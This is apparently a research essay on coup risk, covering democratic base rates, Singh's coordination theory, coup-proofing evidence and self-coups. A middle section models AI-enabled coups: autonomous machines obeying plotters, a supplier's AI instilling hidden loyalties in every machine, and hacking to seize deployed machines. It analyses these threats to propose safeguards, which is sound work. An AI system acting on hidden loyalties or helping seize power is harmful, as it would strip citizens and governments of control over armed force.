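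Spain's income had reached $7,390 by 1976, above the level past which Przeworski and Limongi found no democratic breakdowns, but the country held its first free election since 1936 only in 1977. Its wealth did not prevent the 1981 coup attempt. Spain fits their finding only because the coup failed. If enough commanders had joined for it to succeed, their data would include a breakdown above that level.

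Thailand's army removed elected governments in 2006 and 2014. Zhu's tabulation of Powell and Thyne's list shows 12 coup attempts there, 8 of them successful. Svolik finds coups most likely in former military dictatorships, and Thailand is one. Repeated coups have also kept its democracy too young to consolidate. By 2014 its income per person was near, and possibly above, the inflation-adjusted threshold of $12,500, though estimates from different decades are hard to compare precisely. That makes Thailand the closest case to a military exception to the income rule. In 2008, during mass protests, the army's chief publicly advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup because giving advice is legal, but it is still a sign of the army's political power.

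### Estimating a rate from zero events

Statisticians can estimate a rate above zero for coups even when none have occurred, but they need to know how many years passed without one. Dividing zero coups by the number of years would give a rate of zero, implying that a coup is impossible. The Skeptonomics blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* counts 1,076 country-years in democracies at least fifty years old, with no return to dictatorship and therefore no coup that ended democracy.

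One method gives an upper bound on the yearly risk, p. The chance of 1,076 years without an event is (1 − p)^1076, which equals 5% when p is 0.28%. If the risk were any higher, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years, gives almost the same answer. The blog's bound is 0.34% because it used a stricter cutoff of 2.5%.

The upper bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, so it is too high for a best guess. A forecaster can get a best guess by choosing a prior for p and updating it with the record. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the estimate after n years without a coup is 1/(n + 2), known as the rule of succession. This amounts to adding one imaginary year with a coup and one without to the record. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, adds half a year of each, which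 gives 0.5/(n + 1).

Each cell below gives the yearly risk, followed by the thirty-year risk in brackets.

| Class with no breakdown | Country-years | Upper bound | Rule of succession | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies aged 50 or more | 1,076 | 0.28% (8.0%) | 0.09% (2.7%) | 0.05% (1.4%) |
| Democracies above $6,055, 1950–1990 | 736 | 0.41% (11.5%) | 0.14% (4.0%) | 0.07% (2.0%) |
| United States alone, 1950–2025 | 76 | 3.9% (69%) | 1.3% (32%) | 0.6% (18%) |

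The upper bound is about six times the Jeffreys estimate in every row, though both use the same record. If France in 1958, a doubtful case, belonged to the first row and counted as a success, the Jeffreys estimate for that row would triple to 0.14% a year.

These formulas also treat every country-year as independent evidence, but the 1,076 years come from only 25 countries, a president usually serves for at least four years, and a recession can hit many countries at once. Using 25 observations instead of 1,076, the blog gets a yearly risk of 3.7%, which it considers too high. It settles on a range of 0.2% to 1% a year, or 6% to 26% over thirty years, which corresponds to about 500 and 100 independent observations respectively. The choice of range is a judgement, but it is far more defensible than the estimate the blog set out to criticise, Przeworski's 1 in 1.8 million chance that either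 side would reject the result of an American election, because a record of a hundred or so democracies cannot support a number that small.

### How few countries resemble the United States

The United States is old, rich and presidential, and very few other democracies are all three. Most old, rich democracies, such as Sweden, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, have parliamentary governments, in which the prime minister needs the legislature's support to stay in office. Costa Rica has been a presidential democracy since 1949, but it is much poorer than the United States. South Korea is rich and presidential, but it became a democracy only in the late 1980s, and its president attempted a self-coup in 2024.

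American democracy was 218 years old in 2018 according to Polity but only 98 according to V-Dem, which starts the count after women won the vote. With Polity's dates, Treisman's model gives a risk of up to 1 in 25 a year around the Civil War and in the late nineteenth century. With V-Dem's dates, the risk reaches 1 in 8 in the 1930s, because the model treats the United States as a young democracy in a depression. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* examines five earlier periods in which many Americans thought their democracy was in danger.

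Forecasters who want a coup rate for the United States often have to rely on informal estimates. One online forum contributor estimated the annual base rate at about 0.3% for old, rich democracies and about 3% for presidential ones. The contributor did not list the countries or coups, or say whether the figures included failed attempts, so nobody can check them. The 0.3% figure is close to the upper bound for democracies aged fifty or more, which makes it a cautious estimate for successful coups. As the contributor acknowledged, it also does not account for how few democracies in that class are presidential.

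The 3% is probably much too high for the United States, because many presidential democracies have been poor or young. Treisman found that presidential systems had a 20% to 30% higher risk of breakdown after allowing for income, age and other factors, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Raising 0.3% by 30% gives about 0.4%. But Svolik found that a presidential constitution makes takeovers by elected leaders more likely in new democracies, so any adjustment for having a president should apply mainly to the risk of such takeovers.

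## Coups as coordination problems, and what changes when machines replace soldiers

About half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, some with only a handful of troops. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains this by what soldiers expect one another to do. Most of them want to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when enough of them believe that the others will go along with it.

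Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects two older theories, which Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more competent side wins. The other treats it as an election among officers, each of whom backs the side he agrees with.

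### One soldier's choice

Suppose a soldier learns that a coup has begun and must either back it or stay loyal to the government. His outcome depends on his choice and on who wins. The illustrative numbers below rate each outcome for him. The lowest is for backing a coup that fails, since the penalty is often prison or death.

| | Coup wins | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He backs the coup | a = 2 | b = −4 |
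| He stays loyal | d = 0 | c = 2 |

Let p be the probability he gives to the coup winning. Backing it is then worth pa + (1 − p)b to him on average, and staying loyal is worth pd + (1 − p)c. Backing it is the better choice when

p > (c − b) / ((a − d) + (c − b)).

Here a − d is what he gains by joining a coup that wins, and c − b is what he loses by joining one that fails. In the example the gain is 2 and the loss is 6, so the threshold is 6/8, and he joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of succeeding.

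Suppose that every soldier has these payoffs and that the coup wins if half the army backs it. Each soldier does what he expects the others to do, so the coup wins if they all expect each other to join and fails if they all expect each other to stay loyal. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no soldier gains by being the only one to act differently. Every soldier gets 2 in either case, so only their expectations determine which outcome occurs. An army can even end up backing a coup that most of its soldiers dislike. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, describes a plotter with a tenth of the army who wins because the soldiers on the other side never find out that they are the majority.

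Grievances and fear change a soldier's payoffs. If he hates the government so much that joining a winning coup is worth 6 to him instead of 2, his threshold falls to 0.5. If joining a failed coup is worth −10 to him instead of −4, it rises to 0.86. Some soldiers would rather have stayed loyal even if the coup wins, which makes a smaller than d. With a = −1, the formula gives a threshold of 1.2, and since no probability exceeds 1, such a soldier never joins. Coordination theory works best for armies with few soldiers like him. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016) makes a related objection: game theory has to start from a country's history, because places where bloodless coups are routine differ from Chile in 1973, where the coup was a complete break with legitimacy.

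Andrew Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017) models many officers who each want to join a coup only if others do. When a regime survives an attempt, every officer learns that it is fairly strong and knows that the others have learned this too. After that, the officers may never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the rest to hold back. The model also has equilibria in which coups happen later, so an old regime isn't necessarily safe. But the model explains why new regimes are so prone to coups, and it offers another reason why coup risk falls as democracies age, which is that survival discourages plotters even if nothing about the regime has improved.

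Singh explains the coup trap, the tendency of one coup to lead to more, in a similar way. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says a successful coup makes soldiers more willing to back the next one, because they expect their colleagues to back it and are less afraid that it will start a civil war. Spain's civil war began with a coup that neither side could finish, and Singh says officers fear a repeat. Some officers say they backed the side that was starting to win although they preferred the other.

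### Success by rank

Singh's list has 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, and he interviewed coup participants for about 300 hours. He separates coups led from the top of the army, usually by generals, from those led by majors and colonels and those led by captains and below. The higher the rank of the leaders, the more likely they were to succeed. He argues that senior officers have the connections and authority to convince everyone else that the coup has already succeeded.

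Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, quantify a similar division for 1950 to 2017. They classify plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite rather than by rank, because some armies have promoted so many officers that rank means little. Egypt's 1952 coup is attributed to outsiders, whom they call combat officers, although a general took part. The 1954 coup there is attributed to elite officers because its leader, Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, already sat on the ruling junta. The dataset counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days.

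| Plotters | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

The familiar success rate of one half is accurate for neither group, and it hides why regions differ. Combat officers led 45% of the attempts in Asia, where 56% of all attempts succeeded, and 66% in sub-Saharan Africa, where 46% succeeded. Applying each group's worldwide success rate to each region's mix of plotters gives 55% for Asia and 45% for sub-Saharan Africa, so the mix accounts for nearly all of the gap. A forecaster judging a plot by a defence minister should therefore start from about 76% rather than 50%, though few of these attempts took place in rich, old democracies.

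The gap fits Singh's theory, but it would also appear if coups were battles, since generals command more troops. Insiders may also be better at judging which plots will work and may call off the bad ones. Cases where the stronger side lost are better evidence. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had the support of the top military commanders and, according to Orbach's summary of Singh, far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's side spread the impression that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off an attack on the parliament, and lost.

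Coups also tend to involve less fighting than battles. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports Singh's finding that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. But just under half of all attempts involve deaths (De Bruin 2019, *Will there be blood*). Many coups turn into fights, perhaps because the two sides disagree about who is winning.

### Loyalty, grievance and firepower

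Singh concludes that ideology and civilians matter little once a coup has begun. Orbach disputes both points with cases from before 1950, the year Singh's list of coups starts. In the plot against Hitler in July 1944, the plotters told other officers that the whole army had joined them. Few believed it once they learned that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed that soldiers devoted to him would not follow anyone else. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand men occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers were leaning their way until the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down. In both cases soldiers tried to guess what other soldiers would do, as Singh says, but their ideology determined what they guessed, so a theory that leaves it out cannot predict who wins.

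Singh's case studies are also narrow, since seven of the eight come from Ghana. The Strategy Bridge argues that one of the Ghanaian cases, from 1967, is evidence against his argument. The plotters controlled the information other officers received, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. More generally, it suggests that legitimacy may come first, because people are more likely to believe that everyone has abandoned an unpopular government. Legitimacy may also have helped de Gaulle in 1961 and King Juan Carlos in 1981, and every soldier who watched their broadcasts knew the others had heard the same message.

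In Turkey in 2016, rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach thinks this suggests that Singh's emphasis on broadcasting is dated and that Singh underrates street protest. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) similarly criticizes the literature on coups as a whole for concentrating on elites and mostly ignoring ordinary people. Coordination theory can account for protesters if they change what soldiers expect or give soldiers more to lose by backing the plotters. Singh himself says that protesters often succeed because soldiers will not fire on them.

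Grievances explain coup attempts better than they explain coup success. Singh found plotters' grievances hard to establish, even after interviewing a plotter for about six hours and talking to others who knew him. Some plotters convincingly blamed an elected leader's abuses, but Singh later learned that they had started planning years earlier, under different conditions. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he argues that increased insurgent activity did not drive the coups of 2021 and 2022. This seems to conflict with Ben Hammou's account of the Sahel, in which soldiers turn on rulers who are losing a war. Both could be right if a long insurgency angers officers but doesn't determine which year they act.

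Firepower matters most when someone is willing to use it against the plotters. Some rulers keep rival security forces to guard against the army. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état* reports that these forces make coups fail mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate.

### Adding machines to the army

All of these theories assume that armies consist of people. Imagine a force of 700 soldiers and 300 autonomous machines, and suppose again that a coup needs half the force. With no machines, the plotters would need 50% of the soldiers. If they control the machines, they need only 200 of the 700 soldiers, or 29%. If the machines refuse unlawful orders and defend the government, the plotters need 500 soldiers, or 71%.

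Suppose a coup needs half of a country's total military force, and machines make up a share m of that force, where m is at most 0.5. Plotters who control the machines then need (0.5 − m)/(1 − m) of the soldiers. If the machines refuse to take part, the plotters need 0.5/(1 − m) of the soldiers.

| Machines' share of the force | Soldiers needed if plotters control the machines | Soldiers needed if the machines refuse |
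|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | none | all |
| 60% | none | a coup is impossible |

If machines supply 50% of a military's strength and a coup needs half of that strength to succeed, plotters who control the machines need no soldiers. If the machines don't follow the plotters' orders, the plotters need every soldier, and a single loyal one can stop them. We therefore can't infer much about the risk of a coup from the level of automation without knowing whom the machines obey.

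Machines can change the outcome well before they make up half the force, because soldiers take them into account when deciding whether to join. Suppose a soldier thinks every share of his colleagues joining, from none to all, is equally likely. Without machines, he gives the coup a 50% chance, below the 75% he needs to join, and stays loyal. If the plotters control machines making up 30% of the force, he gives it a 71% chance and still stays loyal. Once their machines make up more than a third of the force, the chance passes 75% and he joins. If the other soldiers reason the same way, they join too, and the coup wins with the whole army behind it, although the machines alone could not have won.

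Replacing soldiers with machines could raise the risk of a coup in countries with almost no coups and lower it in countries with many. Suppose that no more than 10% of an old democracy's soldiers would ever join a coup. A coup there would fail without machines, so machines that refuse to take part add little protection. Machines under the plotters' control, however, would make a coup possible once they reached about 44% of the force. Machines that refuse would help more in a country with frequent coups, where plotters might otherwise find the soldiers they need.

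Many of the reasons soldiers hold back would not apply to machines, which have no careers to lose and no relatives among the protesters. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. He thinks rulers with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who had stopped cooperating.

Forethought notes that current military AI systems follow instructions and leave legal judgement to human operators. A fully autonomous force would have no such operators, so it would protect against a coup only if its machines sometimes refused orders that a commander insisted were legal. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to trust machines with such decisions, especially in a constitutional crisis, when authorities may disagree about what the law is. Davidson adds that under current American law it might be legal to program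 military robots to obey the president. Such robots would behave the same as ones built to follow lawful orders until the president gave an illegal order.

### Where the count breaks down

A coup does not need half the force when most of the force does nothing. In Ghana in 1981, ten soldiers were enough. If a share s of the force stands aside, plotters need only half of what remains, or (1 − s)/2, so with 90% standing aside, 5% is enough. Davidson makes the same point about machines, arguing that if 10% secretly obey a plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% win. Neutral machines therefore protect a government much less than machines that resist. In the 1,000-unit example, if the 300 machines stay neutral, plotters need 350 of the 700 soldiers, the same 50% as if the machines did not exist.

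Even soldiers who support the government may stand aside during a coup, because resisting alone is dangerous. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* models this as a coordination problem among the regime's supporters, alongside the one among its opponents. Machines that reliably resisted coups could help solve the supporters' problem, since a loyal officer would know he was not alone. This works only if officers trust the machines. If they suspect the machines secretly obey someone else, a plotter might win by falsely claiming to control them.

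An army is also unlikely to have just one kind of machine. Suppose three suppliers provide 100 machines each, and the plotters control one supplier's. If the other 200 machines resist, the plotters need 400 of the 700 soldiers, or 57%, which is worse for them than if the army had no machines. If the other 200 stand aside, the plotters need 300 soldiers, or 43%. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. But buying from several suppliers offers less protection than it appears to if they all used the same company's AI to build their machines, because that AI could have passed a hidden loyalty to every machine.

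Hacking could change whom the machines obey after the army has deployed them. If 300 machines would have resisted a coup, disabling them lowers the share of soldiers the plotters need from 71% to 50%, and seizing them lowers it to 29%. Forethought thinks today's systems are neither autonomous nor widespread enough for hacking to make a coup possible, but it worries about a future in which a few people have far better hacking tools than everyone else.

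The count also omits people the machines depend on, such as the crews who repair and rearm them. If 300 drones can't fly without 50 technicians, a plotter who controls the drones still needs the technicians, and each of them faces the same choice a soldier does. This restores some of the protection that came from needing soldiers' cooperation, but it would weaken if robots took over the repairs, and Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could do manual work too. Contractors who write and update the software can also affect whom the machines obey, whatever the official chain of command. That gives the head of a company with no soldiers a possible route to power that doesn't appear in any of Singh's 471 attempts.

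## Coup-proofing and its record

A coup plotter needs soldiers to cooperate, so rulers who fear their own officers try to make that cooperation hard to get, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. Proposals to divide control of military AI also aim to keep any one person from commanding enough force to seize power, and the record of coup-proofing is the closest historical evidence on whether that works. Dividing an army makes coups less likely to succeed, but it does not reliably reduce the number of attempts and can provoke them.

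### How three regimes held on

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970 and none in the following three decades. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) tries to explain this change and the survival of the regimes in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. Quinlivan chose three regimes that had lasted, so his study describes how successful coup-proofing works but can't show how often it fails.

Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people with family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler. Saddam Hussein relied on relatives and men from his home town of Tikrit, and married two of his daughters to key officials. But the supply of such people is limited. Quinlivan calculated that even if every man in his twenties and thirties serves, a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers, roughly the lower ranks of one division. Saddam's tribe had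 about 20,000 members, or 0.1% of Iraqis. Syria's ruling Alawite minority, 12% of the population, could have supplied at most 13.7 men of that age for every 1,000 Syrians, while Northern Ireland's security forces needed about 20 per 1,000 residents.

The regimes also used counterbalancing, which means setting up other armed forces that can fight the regular army. Quinlivan argues that a rival force has to be loyal, close to the capital and well enough armed to stop units that move on the palace, but needn't be able to win a civil war. It should also answer to the ruler through a chain of command outside the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia put its National Guard, which recruits from tribes that fought for the kingdom's founder, between the capital and the regular army's bases on the borders. In Iraq, the Republican Guard grew from one brigade in 1980 to 28 after 1987, far more than Saddam's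 home town of Tikrit could fill. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

Several security agencies watched the army and one another. Iraq had only one security chief in June 1973, Nazim Kzar, and he nearly carried out a coup himself. The regimes also trained their officers well. Quinlivan argues that this helps prevent coups because skilled officers want several times the strength of the guard before they move. They must therefore bring in more units and send more messages, which makes the security agencies more likely to catch them.

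Rulers also spend money on the army to keep it content. Zambia's president Kenneth Kaunda gave his soldiers subsidised beer, according to an earlier study cited in Powell's *Coups and Conflict* (2012). Other rulers purge officers they distrust, or rotate commanders between posts before they can build a personal following. A purge is dangerous because its targets may still command troops when they hear of it. Mauritania's 2008 coup followed the dismissal of the heads of the armed forces. The political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth argues that dictators therefore purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, especially just after taking power in a coup themselves.

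Democracies rely mainly on political control. Legislatures set the army's budget, civilians choose its commanders, and officers run their own profession in return for staying out of politics. The early United States also kept its army tiny. Powell recounts that it had shrunk to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon to 80 privates and a few officers, none above the rank of captain.

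A guard force can itself become a threat. In late 1983 Syria's president, Hafez al-Asad, fell ill and suspected that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, four brigades that Asad had created to prevent coups. Asad brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into Damascus, and the two sides faced each other for over a month until Rifaat backed down. The other forces stopped him, which is the purpose of counterbalancing. But during the standoff the sheikhs of one Alawite sect also reportedly ordered their followers to quit the Defence Companies, so Rifaat could not count on all of his men.

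### Fewer successes, but not fewer attempts

Powell tested coup-proofing in 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. One of his measures was an index by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer that combines the number and size of the forces that rival the army. The index covers only 1966 to 1986, and they interpolated about three quarters of its values from neighbouring years.

Powell estimated two linked equations, one for the chance of a coup attempt in a given year and one for the chance that an attempt succeeds. He linked them because the coups that people launch are not a random sample of the coups they consider. The table shows his estimates for a country that moves from a low value of each measure to a high one, generally from the 20th to the 80th percentile. "No clear effect" means he could not distinguish the effect from chance.

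| Measure | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Also falls |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier | Falls by 31% | No clear effect |
| Paramilitaries' share of all forces | No clear effect | Falls by 31% |
| Belkin and Schofer's index | No clear effect | Falls from 69% to 36% |
| Number of separate ground forces | No clear effect | Falls from 77% to 22% |
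| Purges | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Well-funded armies attempted fewer coups. Rival forces had no clear effect on the number of attempts but made them much more likely to fail. Powell's journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, calls both strategies effective deterrents, so whether rival forces reduce attempts isn't settled. The result for purges is weak evidence either way, because Powell measured them by falls in troop numbers, which may have nothing to do with politics, and by ethnic groups' loss of political power, which is different from their removal from the army. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project*, which measures the ethnic make-up of Middle Eastern armies from 1946 to 2013, argues for distinguishing a group's political power from its presence in the army.

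His results also complicate the link between poverty and coups. In a model without spending per soldier, a fall from the 80th to the 20th percentile of income per head raised the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 2.2% to 3.5%, but income made no clear difference once that spending was included. Powell concludes that earlier researchers may have overstated the role of income. But rich countries can afford to pay their armies well, so higher spending may be one way that wealth prevents coups.

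Erica De Bruin has collected the most detailed evidence on rival forces. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) describes her dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, which records how each force is commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combined cross-national data with sixteen case studies and found that rival forces make coups fail mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, her work on developing countries also found that counterbalancing with rival forces often backfires by provoking the coups that rulers wanted to avoid. Regular officers may see a new force as a threat to their budget and status, which gives them a reason to attempt a coup before it is strong enough to stop them.

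A ruler can end up more or less secure overall, because more attempts can cancel out a lower success rate. Suppose a country has a 3% chance of an attempt each year, and rival forces cut the chance of success from 69% to 36%, as in Powell's estimate for the Belkin and Schofer index. If attempts stay the same, the chance of a successful coup falls from 2.1% to 1.1% a year. If attempts double, it is 2.2%, slightly higher than before. The break-even point is a 1.9-fold rise in attempts, or a 3.5-fold rise for the larger drop in the table, from 77% to 22%. A ruler who only wants to stay in power might accept any increase smaller than that. The rest of the country has less reason to, since failed coups also kill people.

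The best method also depends on who is plotting. In the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence work better against elite officers, while social spending works better against lower-ranking ones. Counterbalancing therefore helps most against the plotters who are otherwise most likely to succeed. Ülgül and Demir conclude that a country with an army as politically active as Turkey's needs several methods at once.

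Even successful coup-proofing may only delay a coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports that coups became rarer but that rulers, who stayed in office longer, still ran a high risk of eventually falling to one. Suppose, for example, that half of all rulers eventually fall to a coup. If rulers last five years on average, a country has a successful coup in 10% of years. If they last twenty, it has one in 2.5% of years. A forecaster who counts country-years would see a fourfold drop in coups, even though each ruler's chance of falling to one had not changed.

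### Why simple comparisons mislead

Rulers have the most reason to coup-proof when they already expect a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 fragile countries each have an 8% yearly risk of an attempt and 50 stable ones have a 1% risk. Rival forces cut either risk by a quarter, and 40 of the fragile countries have them but only 10 of the stable ones do. The average risk is then about 5% in countries with rival forces and 2.4% in countries without. Comparing these averages would suggest that the forces double the risk, although they reduce it.

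The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If Sudduth is right that dictators purge when their officers are too weak to retaliate, purges will look safer than they are, because rulers avoid them at dangerous moments. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) extends this argument about timing to counterbalancing and examines how a failed coup affects that strategy. A failed coup may be a good time for a ruler to build up rival forces, since the plotters are in prison or exile and other officers are afraid of looking disloyal. Any coup-free years that follow would then be due partly to the failed coup and partly to the new forces.

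Powell's linked equations correct for differences between the coups that people launch and those they abandon, but not for rulers' reasons for coup-proofing. Strong rulers may find it easier to create rival forces, in which case some of the fall in coups' success rate reflects the ruler's strength. De Bruin's case studies help with this problem because they let her check whether the rival forces resisted.

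### The price in war and civil war

Coup-proofing can weaken an army against foreign enemies. Before the 1973 war with Israel, the Soviet Union sent Egypt and Syria several hundred new T-62 tanks each. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, but Syria gave them to its guards and two divisions held in reserve, so the divisions that opened its attack went without its best tanks. Iraq's army chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

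Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that rival forces weaken a military by taking resources from the regular army and making the armed forces harder to coordinate. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found in a 2011 statistical study of wars between states that counterbalancing makes armies less effective. Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) attributes Iraq's better performance late in its war with Iran to looser political controls on some units. Quinlivan similarly reports that when defeat looked possible in 1987, the regime expanded the Republican Guard and moved competent officers into it from outside Saddam's circle.

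Rulers can also lower the risk of a coup at the expense of a higher risk of civil war. In his work on Africa, Philip Roessler argues that excluding rival ethnic groups from government makes it harder for them to stage a coup but gives them more reason to rebel. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, argues that the risk of civil war depends on how much the ruler fears a coup, because a ruler who fears one is reluctant to send loyal troops away from the capital to fight rebels. Excluding a group can also provoke a coup. Powell's dissertation links Kenya's failed 1982 coup to President Daniel arap Moi's promotion of his own ethnic group, the Kalenjin, at the expense of others.

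Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for over thirty years. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries on two measures of counterbalancing. No coup removed him, but his army could not stop the foreign-backed rebels who drove him out in 1997. Rebels also ended the Asad family's rule in Syria in December 2024. Neither defeat counts as a coup, so a falling coup rate can overstate how secure such regimes are.

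### Several suppliers for military AI

Rival armies resemble the divided supply and command that Forethought recommends for military AI. In both cases, a plotter who wins over one part of the armed forces still has to deal with the rest. Kzar nearly succeeded in 1973 partly because Iraq had no second security service to watch him. A government that bought all its military AI from one company would be similarly dependent on that company.

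But buying machines from several companies does not stop one general from commanding them all. Rifaat al-Asad met resistance because other generals controlled the other forces. A government would need several suppliers, mainly to protect against a company that has built hidden loyalties into its machines, and limits on command to protect against an officer or official who controls them openly.

Machines also have no pay or privileges to lose under a new ruler, so they lack the incentive that makes rival forces resist. The estimated reductions in coup success, which range from 31% to 72%, are for forces made up of people, so forecasters should not apply them to machines.

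The analogy is weakest when the plotter is the head of state. Every chain of command in Quinlivan's three regimes led to the ruler, so the coup-proofing that protected Hafez al-Asad from his officers gave Syrians no protection from him. A president who commands every supplier's machines would face no rival force and would also escape the limit Quinlivan calculated, since a ruler with obedient machines would not need 70,000 kinsmen to fill a division. The closer precedent for this case is political control in democracies, where legislatures and courts limit what the executive can do with the army.

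It would be safer for governments to divide the supply and command of military AI from the start than to break up a monopoly later. De Bruin's finding that rival forces can provoke coups suggests that it is dangerous to threaten a powerful group before anyone can stop it. A company that already supplied most of a country's military AI, and had built hidden loyalties into it, would have a reason to attempt a coup before a competitor's machines arrived.

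Any division would be hard to keep because it would weaken military performance. Systems from different suppliers may work together badly, as Iraq's army and Republican Guard did, and commanders in an arms race would press for a single integrated system. Forethought expects that competition could push militaries to adopt AI without adequate safeguards, and it acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends. Saddam and Asad had good reason to maintain their rival forces, which kept them in power, but a president would have a reason to undo a division that limited his or her own power. Someone else would therefore need the authority to keep it in place.

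## Self-coups and gradual takeovers by elected leaders

Coup-proofing does not protect a country from its own ruler. Since the end of the Cold War, elected leaders have ended more democracies than soldiers have, some in one night and others over more than a decade.

### Sudden and gradual power grabs

Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, drew the distinction between self-coups and executive aggrandizement that many political scientists now use. She defines a self-coup, which she calls an executive coup, as a freely elected leader suspending the constitution outright to gain power in one sweep. In aggrandizement, elected leaders make each change by vote or lawful decree, so they can claim a democratic mandate for it. Both leave the same leader in charge, whereas an ordinary coup aims to replace the leader.

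Turkey is one of Bermeo's examples of aggrandizement. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more control over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

Ecuador is harder to classify. In 2007, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's plan to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. Correa then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. Closing a legislature is the classic act of a self-coup, but voters had approved the assembly that did it, and Bermeo treats the case as aggrandizement.

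In Asia Times in December 2024, John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the three compilers of the Colpus coup dataset, define a self-coup as illegal action by a sitting leader against others in the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain power. They therefore leave out President Evo Morales of Bolivia, who escaped term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval, although voters had refused to lift them in a 2016 referendum. A legality test works badly once a leader controls the courts, because judges can then approve almost anything. The political scientist Aurel Croissant, quoted in OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), looks instead at whether the leader or the leader's supporters tried to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional job.

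### How many self-coups there have been

Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) drew on eight datasets and found that researchers disagree even on where and when self-coups have happened. Their totals differ mainly because they define self-coups differently. In his thesis, *Coups and Autocoups*, Zhu counts only leaders who tried to stay in office past their original limit, for example.

| Compiler | What counts | Period | Events | Share that succeeded |
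|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermeo | Elected leader suspends the constitution outright | 1990–2013 | 6 | Not given |
| Chin and Wright | Illegal power grab by an elected leader | 1945–2024 | 46 | Over 80% |
| Zhu | Attempt to stay past the original limit on time in office | 1945–2023 | 83 | 77% |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegitimate move to keep or extend power | 1950–2022 | 147 | Not given |
| Powell and Thyne, for comparison | Coup | 1950–2024 | 491 | 50% |

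Goldsmith also lists 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria, so a slightly looser rule could have given him well over 200 events. Zhu reasons that because a coup cuts a leader's time in office short, its counterpart, which he calls an autocoup, should be an attempt to extend it. He therefore discarded 229 of the 279 cases in an existing list of takeovers by sitting leaders, since those leaders had gained power without extending their time in office. His own count fell as he refined the coding, from 110 attempts and 87 successes in his September 2024 draft, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, to 83 attempts and 64 successes in the final version.

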